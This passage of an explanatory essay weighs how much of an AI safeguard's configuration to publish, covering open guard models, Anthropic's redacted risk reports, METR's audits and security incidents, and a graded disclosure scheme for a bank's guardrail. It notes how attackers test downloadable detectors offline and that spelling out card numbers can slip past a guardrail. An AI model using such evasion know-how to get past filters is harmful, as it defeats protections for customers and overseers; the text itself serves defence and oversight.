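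OpenAI's Model Spec, also public since 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave and whose instructions should take priority. Its 2025 editions required models to treat OpenAI's non-public policies and system messages as privileged, so OpenAI published a set of principles while keeping other rules private. Neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's system prompts give the score at which a classifier flags an account, which is the kind of detail a fraudster would most want.

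Developers of open-weight guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, let anyone download the detector. Outsiders can then measure its errors, as Uppala did with Privacy Filter. Attackers can also test as many messages as they like on their own computers, where no company can count their failed attempts or close their accounts. A bank that uses such a model can still hide its threshold, its exceptions and any patterns it has added, but it should assume that a determined attacker has already studied the model.

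Companies can also describe a safeguard without publishing its settings. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models, with evaluations of the monitoring and a list of important limitations. A separate section covers what the company redacts from such reports. Readers still have to trust that the redacted passages wouldn't change their conclusions.

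### Confidential access for auditors

An auditor who reads the full version can check whether that trust is justified. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in this way. Three METR researchers relied entirely on the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they described as relatively lightweight.

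Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The right to veto is still a problem, because reviewers may soften criticism in advance and the public might never hear of a review the company vetoed.

The terms have since changed. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) also covers the arrangement and the questions it raises about independent oversight. Auditors who spend months among a company's employees learn much more than visitors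 do, but they may become reluctant to criticise those employees.

Anthropic can still redact non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers freely gave their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but can't judge it themselves.

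The missing evidence can matter even when every public sentence is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

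Redactions don't always make a report misleading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Auditors can make such a statement only if they know what was redacted. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. For a later review, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version left out.

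Sharing confidential material with auditors gives attackers another place to look for it. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole an access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

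The bank could reduce this risk by having its auditor work on the bank's computers, so that the word list and thresholds never leave the bank. It could let the auditor choose a random sample of violation records, because a sample chosen by the bank might leave out the worst mistakes. The contract could allow the bank to remove entries, such as the name "Project Heron", from the published findings, but not to block publication. The auditor should also be free to state whether any conclusion depends on a removed passage.

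### A graded scheme for the bank

The bank can publish the parts of its configuration that help honest people and are of little use to a thief, and restrict the rest.

| Level | What belongs there | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The purpose of each kind of rule, limits that other software enforces, overall error rates, and how to contest a decision | Anyone |
| Confidential review | Full policy text, test results with missed examples, and a sample of violation records | Auditors and approved researchers |
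| Restricted | Fraud thresholds, signatures of known attacks, exceptions, and confidential names on word lists | Staff who maintain or approve the rules, and auditors |
| Outside the configuration | Passwords, access keys and tokens | Only the programs that use them, and the few people who manage them |

The pattern for card numbers can be public, because the format and the Luhn formula already are. A signature that recognises the wording of a recent attack should stay restricted, because attackers who read it could reword the attack. Items can move between access levels. Once the bank has replaced the signature with a better method, it can let researchers study the old one.

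Publishing detailed error rates can also help attackers. The bank can announce that its guardrail catches 95% of card numbers in its tests without revealing which ones it misses. But if it adds that the guardrail catches only half of the numbers that customers spell out as words, a thief learns that spelling out a number will often get it past the guardrail. The bank could give this second figure to its auditor immediately and publish it after fixing the problem.

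Restricted rules will probably leak eventually, through a former employee, a careless log entry or persistent probing. So before relying on the guardrail, the bank should give its testers the full configuration and have them attack it. It should also give every exception an end date, so that a leaked one soon stops working.

Credentials should be kept outside the configuration at every level. The configuration can contain a label such as "payments-key", and the program that calls the payment system can use it to fetch the key from a separate, protected store. Someone who copies the configuration gets only the label. If the key leaks, the bank can issue a new one without changing the rules. It should also replace keys on a regular schedule, since a thief who has copied one may use it unnoticed for months.
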